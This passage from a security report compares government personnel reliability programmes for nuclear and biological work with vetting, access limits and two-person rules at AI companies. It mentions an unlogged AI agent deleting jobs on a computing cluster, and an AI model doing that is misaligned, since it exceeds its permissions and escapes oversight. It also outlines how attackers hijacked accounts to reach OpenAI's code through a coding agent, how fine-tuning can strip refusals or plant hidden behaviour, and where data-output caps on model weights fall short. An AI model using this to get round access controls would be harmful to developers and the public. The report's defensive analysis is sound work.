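Managers at the Energy Department can nominate further posts for the Human Reliability Program (HRP). But the department's *What Is the HRP?* says they must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make this unnecessary, and use those controls if practical. This order is sensible because someone who cannot reach the material does not need a yearly psychological interview.

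#### Getting in

Officials interview an Army candidate about the programme and any disqualifying facts. They also review the candidate's personnel and security records, confirm that the candidate's security investigation is current and favourable, and arrange a medical evaluation and a drug test.

A candidate for the Energy Department's Human Reliability Program (HRP) needs a "Q" clearance, which permits access to information up to Top Secret. The supervisor reviews the candidate's conduct, and a doctor assesses the candidate using a physical examination, a written psychological test and an interview with a psychologist. The process also includes drug and alcohol tests, an evaluation by management and a review of the security file. For some posts, the current regulation, *General requirements for HRP certification* (eCFR), also requires a counterintelligence evaluation that may include a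 polygraph test.

Some findings rule a person out automatically. In the Army's 2009 programme, these included a current diagnosis of drug or alcohol dependence, drug abuse within five years of the first interview, and drug trafficking within fifteen years of it. Other findings called for judgement, including older drug use, a suicide attempt, a medical condition that impairs concentration, or an attempt to conceal relevant information.

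A certifying official decides whether to admit or disqualify someone. In the Army, the commander or director of the laboratory appoints this official and reviews every disqualification. The commander or director can also overturn a decision to admit someone if the official made it unfairly, inconsistently or on inaccurate information. This protects against an official who is too harsh or too friendly.

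#### Staying in

Staff enrolled in the personnel reliability programme at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick had to monitor their own reliability and that of their colleagues, tell the certifying official about anything that might affect their work, and tell doctors that they were in the programme. Edwin, who was the official responsible for select agents there, describes enrolled staff in *Personnel Reliability Program* as the first line of defence.

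Energy Department staff must requalify every 12 months by repeating the supervisor's review, the medical assessment and the interview with the psychologist. They retake the written psychological test every third year. They also face at least one unannounced drug test and one unannounced alcohol test a year. A worker with a confirmed alcohol reading of 0.02 or more, a quarter of the usual US drink-driving limit, is sent home and barred from these duties for 24 hours. Anyone who takes sick leave for five or more days in a row must see the programme's doctor or psychologist before returning.

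Staff have to report any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment. They also have to report concerns about one another. The department's list of possible concerns includes threats to kill and illegal drug use, but also moodiness, repeated absence and the appearance of unusual stress. A list this broad lets colleagues speak up early, but it also means that most reports will be about people who pose no threat.

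#### Coming out

When a concern arises at the Energy Department, the procedure is as follows.

1. A supervisor who has a reasonable belief or credible evidence that someone is unreliable stops that person's duties at once and keeps them out of the work area, even with an escort.
2. Within 24 hours, the supervisor gives the reasons in writing to the person and to the programme's management official.
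3. The department's security staff investigate if the concern is about security, such as illegal drug use. If it is about safety, the management official evaluates it.
4. The certifying official reinstates the person, continues the removal while they deal with the problem, for example through rehabilitation, or revokes the certification.
5. Someone who loses certification has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing. At a hearing they can present witnesses and, at their own expense, bring a lawyer.

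The first removal is a precaution. It does not mean the person is unfit, and it is not in itself a reason to cut their pay. The final decision is stricter, because the regulation requires any doubt about eligibility to be resolved against the individual. The Department of Energy's amendments, *Human Reliability Program* (2018), clarified the procedures and the burden of proof at hearings.

The Army has more options short of disqualification. A certifying official can restrict someone's duties during a temporary illness or a long absence, and can suspend them while investigating doubts about their reliability. People facing disqualification can respond in writing. They can apply to return later, for instance after treatment for alcohol abuse and a year of strict aftercare, though drug abusers generally cannot. Edwin says that disqualification is neither an adverse personnel action nor a basis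 for discipline.

These programmes do not always run as designed. As of April 2009, the Army had suspended drug testing of the federal civilians in its programme because it was still waiting for approval of the list of posts to test.

### The behavioural screen at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, has a *Biological Surety Program* that is more about health than about catching wrongdoers. It covers researchers and technicians who enter laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, as well as maintenance workers, safety officers, emergency crews who may have to go inside, and administrators with access to restricted areas.

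At NIH, safety specialists tell the medical service what each person will do and which hazards they will face. Clinicians then check whether the person can do physically demanding work in protective equipment, and give any vaccinations the job requires. A behavioural evaluation covers mental stability, tolerance of stress, decision-making and reliability. NIH repeats the assessment periodically, and may bring it forward if the person changes roles, has a new health problem or shows a worrying change in behaviour. It keeps the findings confidential and uses them only to judge suitability and offer clinical support.

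*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (2012), a review of work at the highest containment level, reports that medical and behavioural screening takes one to two months or longer, and the federal background investigation adds to that.

Screening aims to reduce human error and impairment in people who work under pressure with deadly agents. This aim is easier to defend than detecting malice, because illness, exhaustion and mistakes are common enough for an employer to measure whether screening reduces them. Deliberate misuse is so rare that a laboratory could use an ineffective screen for decades without finding out.

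### Whether screening can predict misuse

After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, the US government asked NSABB whether everyone with access to select agents should join a formal reliability programme. A working group studied seven existing schemes, including those of the Army, the Energy Department and NIH, and consulted psychologists and the intelligence community. The board also held a public meeting.

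The board listed desirable traits, such as emotional stability, sound judgement, a good attitude to safety rules and not being vulnerable to coercion, and looked for ways to measure them. Some were extremely hard to measure objectively, and it was unclear whether any of the traits predicted that a person would not become a threat. The board found little evidence that checks beyond the FBI assessment and ordinary hiring practice would identify a dangerous insider.

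Psychological tests often pick up major mental illness, but the board thought that finding someone with malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". A clearance investigation may turn up large debts, an affair or many foreign contacts, any of which could be used to pressure a person, but none of which shows that the person would give in. The board called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for a workforce that ranges from indebted graduate students to tenured professors. Medical examinations were useful for safety, but there was no evidence that they protected against insiders.

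The National Research Council's committee reached similar conclusions. It found good evidence that integrity tests, which ask job applicants about their honesty and past behaviour, predict ordinary misconduct such as theft at work, but no research linking the results to the kinds of behaviour that matter for national security. Mental illness is also a poor predictor of terrorism, as studies have found it no more common among imprisoned terrorists than among the general population.

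Motives change over time as well. The committee cited a study of about 170 Americans who had spied against their country. Money was the only motive for 74 per cent of those who began in the 1980s, but for only 7 per cent of those who began in 1990 or later. That 7 per cent was a single person, so the later group is far too small to learn much from. Still, the difference suggests that an employer who looks mainly for debt may be screening for a motive that has become less common.

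NSABB recommended against a national reliability programme. It thought a burdensome scheme might drive researchers away from the field and so do more harm than the insider threat. It wanted the government to strengthen the FBI assessment. It also wanted laboratories to check references thoroughly, encourage colleagues to report concerns and give principal investigators an active role in oversight. Laboratories that wanted a formal programme could still set one up and study how well it worked.

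The board also had little evidence for these alternatives. It favoured engaged leadership and close teamwork largely because the people it consulted kept recommending them. It had no data showing that these predict or prevent misuse, although it had asked for such data on the formal programmes.

A lack of evidence that formal programmes work does not mean that they fail. If one person in a thousand were malicious, the 600 people in the Army's programme would more likely than not include none, so a study of that size could not show whether the screening worked.

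#### The case for reliability programmes

Amy Smithson, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, argued for these programmes at the board's public meeting. In *Remarks of Amy E. Smithson, PhD* (Smithson, 2009), she proposed psychological examinations at hiring and at regular intervals. Between examinations, scientists would report their own difficulties, colleagues would report unusual behaviour, and supervisors would carry out a serious review each year. She mentioned a nuclear programme in which supervisors must answer 16 yes-or-no questions about each worker, covering matters such as dishonesty, persistent disgruntlement and threats.

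Much of her argument concerns personal problems that are common and usually temporary. Somebody going through a divorce or a bereavement may make dangerous mistakes, and a supervisor who hears about it early can move them to other work and help them get treatment. Her example was a colleague so preoccupied with planning her wedding that her judgement in the laboratory might suffer. Catching such problems can do some good even if the programme never identifies a future criminal or terrorist.

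Smithson also argued that staff can weaken blackmail by telling their employer in confidence about anything embarrassing in their private lives, because a blackmailer can then no longer threaten to reveal it to the employer. She gave the example of an intelligence consultant who received a clearance after declaring a leading role in a sexual fetish society. She acknowledged that a blackmailer could still threaten to tell the public.

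Another argument for vetting is deterrence. The National Research Council noted that polygraph tests might put off bad applicants, or lead employees to confess, even if the machine cannot detect lies. The same could be true of any check that people believe in. This benefit is hard to measure, since the people who stay away leave no record. But a check may make an employer overconfident. Industrial psychologists have warned that a company that starts testing applicants for honesty might turn off its cameras and end up with more theft.

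Smithson accepted that scientists would want data showing that such programmes reduce misbehaviour, and expected the board to find some in the nuclear industry and the police. A month later the board reported that there was very little. The evidence therefore best supports the claim that these programmes help people in difficulty and prevent some accidents, with hardly any evidence that they identify future attackers.

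### Ten malicious people among ten thousand

A formal screen produces far more false alarms than correct detections, as do reports of worrying behaviour, and it also misses some of the people it is meant to find. For example, if a screen catches 80 per cent of the 10 malicious people among 10,000 staff and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, it finds 8 malicious people, misses 2 and wrongly flags about 500 others.

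- Malicious people flagged: 0.80 × 10 = 8
- Harmless people flagged: 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500
- Share of flagged people who are malicious: 8 ÷ 508 ≈ 1.6 per cent

More than 98 per cent of the people flagged have done nothing wrong and do not intend to. The screen also misses two of the ten.

Real screening tools may well be less accurate. The National Research Council worked through a similar example for a polygraph test, also with 10,000 employees and 10 spies. The examiner can set the test to catch most of the spies or to clear most of the innocent employees, but not both.

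| Screen | Malicious people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented screen above | 8 of 10 | About 500 | 1.6% |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | About 40 | About 5% |

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of a test that screens for a rare kind of person. The strict polygraph setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but still passes eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everybody would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

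A flag from the hypothetical screen is still informative, because it raises the chance that a person is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 63. For half of the flagged people to be malicious, the screen would have to flag only about 1 in 1,250 harmless people.

A second check can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. An equally accurate second check of the 508 flagged people would flag about 6 malicious people and 25 harmless ones, so about one in five of those who failed both would be malicious. But the two checks together would miss four of the original ten malicious people. These figures also assume that the checks make unrelated mistakes. Access records, or a conversation with the person about what happened, may be independent of the first check, but a psychologist who has read a colleague's worried notes is not.

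An employer's response at each stage should depend on how easily it can be undone. Keeping someone away from a dangerous pathogen for a week on full pay may be reasonable even when the chance of malice is under 2 per cent, because the possible harm is so large, but dismissing them or warning other employers is not. The Energy Department's immediate removal fits this principle quite well, since it is provisional and comes with written reasons.

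Under the rule of resolving doubt against the individual, some harmless people will permanently lose their certification after a false alarm, because harmless people often cannot prove that they are harmless. The rule is easier to justify if those people can move to other work without a mark against them.

### Vetting at AI companies

Before hiring an engineer, an AI company normally buys a background check from a commercial firm. The firm confirms the candidate's identity, education and past jobs and looks for criminal records, but it has no access to intelligence files. The company cannot search the FBI's databases itself. The laboratory at Galveston used both a commercial check and the FBI assessment.

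American law also limits how far a private company can copy the government's reliability programmes. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows an employer to require a medical examination of existing staff only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A company that wanted yearly psychological interviews for the staff who handle its model weights would have to be ready to show that the interviews meet both conditions.

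Contractors are an even weaker point, as in the case of Anthropic's loosely screened pool of about 50,000. Stricter screening of that many people would again cause false alarms. A screen that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless people would produce about 2,500 false alarms.

#### Applicants who are not who they claim to be

A background check is of no use if the applicant is using someone else's identity. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The worker had used a real American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI, and had passed four video interviews. The background check found no problems because it covered the person whose identity was stolen. KnowBe4 detected the problem when the laptop it had sent the worker began loading malware.

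This was part of a much larger scheme. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that North Korean workers had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies with the help of accomplices. Most of them seem to want the salary, which goes to the North Korean government, but some have stolen data. AI makes the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives with limited technical skills had used its Claude models to pass interviews and do the work.

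Meeting new staff in person and checking their documents would stop many of these applicants. Fingerprints, which the FBI requires for access to select agents, make it harder to pass as someone else whose prints are on file. These checks do little against a person who applies under their own name, has a clean record and is already working for a foreign state.

#### Proposals for clearances and similar schemes

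Some people want the government to help vet AI staff. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for security clearances and extreme vetting. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. It lists "personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities" among the measures that need cooperation between companies and the government, but not among its ten most important priorities.

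Ordinary security clearances would be poorly suited to vetting frontier AI researchers. The government grants clearances to people who need classified information for their work, and most frontier AI research is not classified. Non-citizens generally cannot get a clearance, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. NSABB rejected clearances for academic biologists partly because they were expensive and typically took months.

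The security risk assessment may be a better model. The government could check fingerprints, criminal records and suspected foreign ties for a limited number of posts, such as those with access to model weights or helpful-only models. Permanent residents could qualify, as they can in biology. This would probably catch some impostors and known foreign agents at a much lower cost than a full clearance. It would require a new law, and it would also need a proper appeal process because many of the early rejections in biology turned out to be wrong.

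Vetting before hiring would also reveal little about how people change after they join. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files. Without new powers, a company can adopt some parts of a reliability programme, such as designated posts, a yearly talk with a supervisor, a duty to report approaches by outsiders, and suspension of access, with pay, while somebody looks into a concern. It could also ask staff each year about outside jobs, but someone would have to check the answers, since Ding's assurances to Google were false.

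## Limiting who can reach dangerous models and materials

Some people who pass vetting later do harm, so employers also limit what each person can reach. The need-to-know rule lets people see only the information their work requires. Least privilege limits their actions in the same way and ends their access when the task is over. Both rules also reduce the damage from honest mistakes and from outsiders who take over an employee's account.

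### Five permissions for one model

Suppose an AI company hires a biologist to find out whether its new model could help someone make a weapon. Giving the biologist "access to the model" could mean at least five things.

| Permission | Who needs it | What a misuser could do |
|---|---|---|
| Query the ordinary model | Most staff | Little more than a customer could, unless the model is unreleased |
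| Query the helpful-only version | Evaluators and some safety researchers, during a test | Get help with a weapon or a cyberattack |
| Fine-tune the model (train it further on extra data) | Researchers who develop it | Remove its refusals or plant hidden behaviour |
| Read the weights | A few engineers, and researchers who study the model's inner workings | Steal the model |
| Change the safeguards | Engineers who maintain the filters and logs | Switch off protection for many users at once |

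The biologist needs the first two permissions, and the second only for the weeks of the test. If the test calls for a fine-tuned version, an engineer can prepare it for her. She has no reason to read the weights. She also needs unfiltered answers, which the company can provide in a separate test system without letting her change the filters on anyone else's traffic.

Some permissions effectively grant others. Anyone who can fine-tune the ordinary model can train away its refusals and get the equivalent of the helpful-only version. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them and do everything else in the table on another computer. A company therefore has to consider what each combination of permissions makes possible. It also has to limit who can grant permissions, since an administrator could grant himself all five.

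Staff can often work with model weights without being able to copy them. The research organisation RAND (2024) recommends replacing direct access with narrow interfaces. For fine-tuning, a secure server could offer researchers one function that runs data through the model and returns the result, and another that sends corrections back through it. The security team has to check such functions carefully, because someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that reads out only one weight at a time.

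Researchers who need more freedom could run their own code on the server, with a limit on how much data comes out. RAND gives the example of one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to extract a model of one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). But 50 people working together would need only 20 months, or five months if a compressed copy a quarter of the size were enough. An overall cap is much stronger. RAND suggests a yearly cap of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights, and 50 people using their full quotas would reach that in about six days.

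RAND proposes an isolated network in a guarded room for work that needs unrestricted access to model weights. Researchers there can use the weights however they like, but cannot take any electronic storage in or out.

These measures protect against theft. RAND's report does not cover misuse through permitted queries, so a company could follow all its advice on reading weights and still let thousands of people query a helpful-only model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 blog post, addresses part of this problem. It recommends that companies list all the models they use internally, including helpful-only versions and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of these models never undergo a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a small team made them for one project and nobody plans to release them. The post also recommends that companies assess every model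 on the list and apply stricter security to any that pose more risk than their best public model.

### Locked zones, escorts and named projects

High-containment laboratories use doors, escorts and paperwork to give people different levels of access. Under the US rules on select agents, a laboratory that holds Tier 1 agents must put at least three barriers between the outside world and the pathogen, such as a fence, a guarded entrance and a locked laboratory. Only approved people can pass the last barrier alone. Cleaners and repair workers without approval need a continuous escort wherever they could get hold of an agent. The official responsible for the laboratory's compliance must specifically approve anyone who enters outside normal hours, a rule that would have applied to Bruce Ivins's long evenings in the containment suite.

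The rules also tie access to particular work. A laboratory's registration covers only the agents, activities and places listed on it, under a named principal investigator, so a team that wants to study another regulated pathogen must first have the registration amended. Some changes to a pathogen, such as making it resistant to a drug used to treat the disease it causes, need separate government approval. A scientist may therefore be allowed to grow a bacterium but not to make it drug-resistant, much as an evaluator may be allowed to query a model but not to fine-tune it.

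Doors control access less precisely than computer permissions, because anyone who enters a room can usually reach everything in it that is not in a locked freezer. But physical limits are easier to see. On a computer network, nobody notices permissions that employees no longer use, and these accumulate as people change teams. RAND advises security teams to remove unneeded permissions frequently and, where a model's weights need stronger protection, to make permissions expire unless somebody renews them.

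Data centres that hold model weights also need physical security. RAND recommends at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route in from a public space, with frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices. These precautions don't stop an employee from copying the weights over the network from home, so a data centre needs controls on network access as well.

### Why the number of people matters

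Each additional person with access adds some risk, as in the earlier example of fifty employees who can switch off a filter. If *n* people each independently have a chance *p* of becoming compromised in a given year, through malice, outside pressure or a stolen account, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People with access | If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance | If each has a 1 in 50 chance |
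|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

The last column uses a figure from Sella Nevo, an author of RAND's report. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he argued that no chief executive has 50 employees whom they can be 98 per cent sure would not steal the weights. He said hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. The 98 per cent is his judgement of how well an employer can know its staff, and nobody has measured the true rate.

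When the total risk of theft is small, cutting the number of people with access by a factor of ten reduces it about as much as making each person a tenth as likely to steal. Cutting access is also more dependable, because an employer can count the people on an access list but has very little evidence that vetting makes those who remain less likely to steal.

The formula assumes independence, so it leaves out causes that affect many people at once. A foreign intelligence service might target a whole team, a round of redundancies might anger hundreds of staff, or one software flaw might expose everybody's account. For a given level of individual risk, shared causes make it less likely that anyone is compromised, but more likely that several people are compromised together. In the extreme case, either all 1,000 people are compromised or none are, so the chance of a compromise is only 1 in 1,000,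 but there would be no honest colleague left to notice it.

Individual risk can also depend on the size of the group. A recruiter with 1,000 people to choose from can look for the one who is most indebted or most resentful. If the company cuts the list to 50, the recruiter may put more pressure on each of them, so the real benefit could be smaller than the one shown in the table. Risk also builds up over time. If each of 50 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise over ten years is 39 per cent.

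Other controls may still stop a compromised employee from stealing anything, so the figures are better for comparing access lists than for predicting thefts.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND built its recommendations around five security levels, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry, government and elsewhere. Each level describes the protection a company would need against a more capable kind of attacker than the level below, and includes all the lower levels' measures. RAND intended the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a formal standard.

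| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks about staff access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and the company logs which accounts use the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; relevant staff, including the whole development team, log in with hardware keys |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Nobody can read the weights directly except on an isolated network; the company caps numbers and screens people with access every six months |
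| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Weights sit in a physically separate system; people with direct access join a reliability programme; no one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network or in special hardware that cannot output them; everybody who enters is supervised |

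Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Level 3 allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies, each of which needs several people's approval. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one person being compromised would be about 10 per cent in a group of 100, 5 per cent in a group of 50 and 2 per cent in a group of 20.

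The experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

They largely agreed about confidential computing, which RAND includes at level 4. The weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip, which runs only approved code and returns only the model's answers. If it works as intended, no employee can read the weights. The hardware was not ready in 2024, and confidential computing would not stop someone from asking the model for help with a weapon. RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies.

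#### Where companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3 but notes that Anthropic has adopted some measures closer to level 4. Anthropic's machines run only approved programs, and its network limits how much data can leave, although level 4 calls for hardware to enforce that limit. The post found less public detail about OpenAI.

This rating may be generous. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders, but Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 excluded sophisticated ones. Level 3 also forbids any route to a highly capable model that avoids the usual monitoring. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms were such a route, and so was the unlogged agent that deleted jobs on its computing cluster. These lapses did not involve theft of weights, so Anthropic may protect its weights better than these other systems.

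The levels can also become outdated. RAND matched each one to what attackers could do in 2024, and AI models have since become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small group with a good model may now be able to do what RAND expected only from a much larger group. If so, a company that meets every requirement of level 3 gets less protection than RAND intended.

### Why research ideas are harder to confine

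A company's research methods can be as valuable as its weights. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), examines how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stealing weights gives a thief one working model, while a stolen training method can be used to improve every later model if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

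Weights are one very large file, so a company can keep them on a few servers and limit how much data comes out. An insight may be only a few sentences long and may exist in code, documents, chat messages, slides and several people's memories. A limit on data transfers doesn't stop someone from sharing an insight from memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, a central part of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

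The workshop gathered the views of 20 experts in May 2025, who worried most about people. Staff might reveal something at a conference or a party, a rival might hire a former employee, or somebody might read a laptop screen on a train. The experts judged several routes, including former employees and exposed passwords, practical even for an amateur with a $1,000 budget.

The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing research into separate areas and letting people into only the ones they need. Like the earlier report, this one has five levels. At level 2, teams share sensitive work informally with those who need it. Level 3 adds written lists of who may enter each compartment, and monitoring of what passes between them. At level 4, the company encrypts each compartment separately, so that even a spy on the staff should reach only one area of research. Level 5 bans remote work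 on the protected ideas and includes living quarters on site. No employee may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

AI tools can undo these divisions. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might answer a question using material that the person asking is not allowed to see. Need-to-know works only if the assistant has the same access limits as the employee using it.

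#### OpenAI's shared code

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that it kept most of its code in a single shared repository, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Anyone who could access the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where many employees could find it.

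Some employees had warned senior managers and the board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. A court filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging a conference room, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia.

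OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository leaves out some of its code, the model weights and other critical details of its models. The company and one of the five sources also said that it has restricted access to sensitive research. These statements are compatible with the employees' account, since a company can restrict access to its most valuable projects and still leave many others open. But the sources are anonymous, and some of what they describe may be years out of date.

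Outsiders have shown that the openness was a practical risk. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, got from a flaw in OpenAI's public forum to the shared repository in less than 72 hours. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help combine two serious flaws and take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those employees had connected the repository to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which gave the researchers access to it. They proposed one harmless change to the code, then stopped without reading the source code or testing how much further they could go.

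The employees whose accounts the researchers took over had done nothing malicious, so stricter vetting would not have helped. Narrower permissions would have reduced what their accounts exposed. Hacktron did not try to reach the weights, so its success is little evidence of how well OpenAI protects them.

OpenAI has been tightening its controls. AsiaOne reports that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. In November, OpenAI announced plans for another security sprint, in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use its models to look for weaknesses. The company has also enforced its rules on individuals. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company accused the three of breaking its protocols, though that does not necessarily mean anything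 reached a competitor.

### Access for vetted outsiders

Developers also give some outsiders access that they deny to the public. Security teams want to find flaws in their own software before criminals do, and biomedical researchers ask legitimate questions that a filter may block. Anthropic therefore offers one underlying model in two versions. In November 2026 it made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and invited organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted defenders versions of its models that refuse fewer security-related requests.

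Such programmes make insiders of people whom the developer does not employ. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company released the model to selected organisations. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as perhaps the most significant of several security lapses at Anthropic that spring.

A developer that approves an organisation still has to know who will log in. The select-agent rules go further and require individual approval for every person with access, even at a registered laboratory. An AI company could likewise give each user a named account that covers one project and expires when the project ends.

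Giving outsiders a model's weights is riskier than only letting them query it, because a developer can close a customer's account but cannot recall copied weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. RAND's level 4 therefore bars all third-party access to the weights.

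### The case against tight compartments

Limits on access slow people down. Nevo accepted that AI companies need hundreds of people to work with the weights, including developers, infrastructure engineers and researchers who study the models' inner workings. Ideas from one project often help another, and people who cannot see each other's work may repeat it or miss a connection. Delays also put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

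A more serious objection is that secrecy can make the work less safe. Evaluators cannot ask to test a model if they do not know it exists. Two projects that look harmless separately may be dangerous together, and only someone who sees both will notice. The restrictions also burden safety research directly. RAND acknowledges that popular software for studying how models work needs full access to the weights, which level 3 does not allow on an ordinary network.

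Nevo replied that most people need to use the weights but don't need to be able to take them away. He suggested limiting output to about 100 bits per second, arguing that people cannot absorb information any faster. If a researcher wants a chart, the server could send the few numbers behind it and the researcher's own computer could draw it. He admitted that this needs new infrastructure and that some employees had complained about using only pre-approved code. People who need to read large parts of the weights can still use the isolated room, though it is costly and hard to provide for many people.

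Companies can also let staff see models without letting them copy or change them. Safety staff could see a list of all internal models, query them and read their test results, but not download the weights or edit the code. This would address much of the worry about hidden risks. But anyone with such broad access would be a valuable target for spies, so the company would have to keep the group small and vet its members carefully.

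Even this arrangement would conflict with the strictest form of compartmentalisation, which bars employees from belonging to more than one top compartment. Under that rule, no safety reviewer could compare what the top compartments contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that the rule is particularly difficult for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company that adopted it would have to exempt safety reviewers or accept that nobody below its top management could see all the risks together.

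It is less disruptive to apply stricter rules first to the few internal models that pose the most risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends this partly because a company can learn the rules' drawbacks before applying them to everybody. It also recommends that companies ask staff how the rules would affect their work, since proposals that ignore these effects tend not to be adopted.

Nobody knows how much work these restrictions delay or prevent. The experts in the 2026 RAND study mostly agreed that strong protection is expensive and that capable states are hard to stop without it, but they disagreed about when it is justified. Both RAND reports rely on expert judgement rather than measurements of lost work. A company could collect better evidence by recording how long people wait for access and how often refusals stop safety research.

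## Approval by a second person or a committee

Even a short access list lets anyone on it act alone, so employers require someone else's agreement for some steps. Under the two-person rule, a partner is present during the step and can interrupt a theft, but rarely asks whether the task should be done at all. Under prior approval, a committee or a senior official examines the plan before the work starts. A committee can ask whether the task should be done, but its members are not in the room if someone departs from the plan.

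### Two keys before the nuclear age

In *Two-Person Control*, a history from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Pedersen (2017) found that companies that moved gold and rented out safe-deposit boxes used the two-person rule about a century before the Cold War. Some security researchers date the rule to the Cold War itself, and most people associate it with officers turning launch keys in a missile silo.

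In 1855 a British railway company carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two different locks, and kept the keys apart so that nobody on the train could open a safe. Edward Ager, a career criminal, stole the gold anyway with help from inside the company. One accomplice gave him a wax impression of the London key, and he was able to copy the other key because a railway employee kept it in an unlocked cupboard.

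Attendants could also defeat the two-key arrangement out of courtesy. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants at safe-deposit companies often handled both keys to a box, sometimes with the customer out of sight. This let one person open the box alone, which the second lock was meant to prevent.

The earliest nuclear example that Pedersen found is a 1962 memorandum from President Kennedy about permissive action links, devices that block the use of a weapon without the right code. One stated aim was to guard against "an individual psychotic". In some versions of the devices, two people each set half of the code, so neither knew all of it.

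### What the second person must be able to do

The US Air Force marks out "no-lone zones" around nuclear weapons, where nobody may be alone. According to Pedersen, people who work there must belong to the personnel reliability programme, have completed the Air Force's training and have been assigned to the task. They must also understand how their task affects the weapon's safety and security, and be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act quickly.

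The ability to detect a wrong act is the hardest condition to meet. A 1979 report for the US Navy required two people but did not mention this ability. A guard who cannot tell a routine adjustment from sabotage would satisfy a rule that required only a second person. For the same reason, an AI company gains little if a manager who cannot read code approves a change to its safety filters.

The second person also needs some way to stop the act. A second key or password provides this, since nothing happens until its holder agrees. A watcher without a key or password, even a junior technician, needs the authority to halt the work, not just to complain afterwards, and confidence that the employer will back the decision.

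Partners should also be reasonably independent, because pairs who always work together are likely to trust each other too much. Pedersen cites an IAEA recommendation to rotate partners so that they don't become complacent. Casinos go further and have people from unrelated departments watch the counting of money, often a cashier and a state gaming official. Bunn (2021), in *Violent extremism and insider threats*, writes that staff see insiders as friends and colleagues, which leads them to explain away warning signs. He lists the two-person rule among the measures that a nuclear organisation cannot rely on alone.

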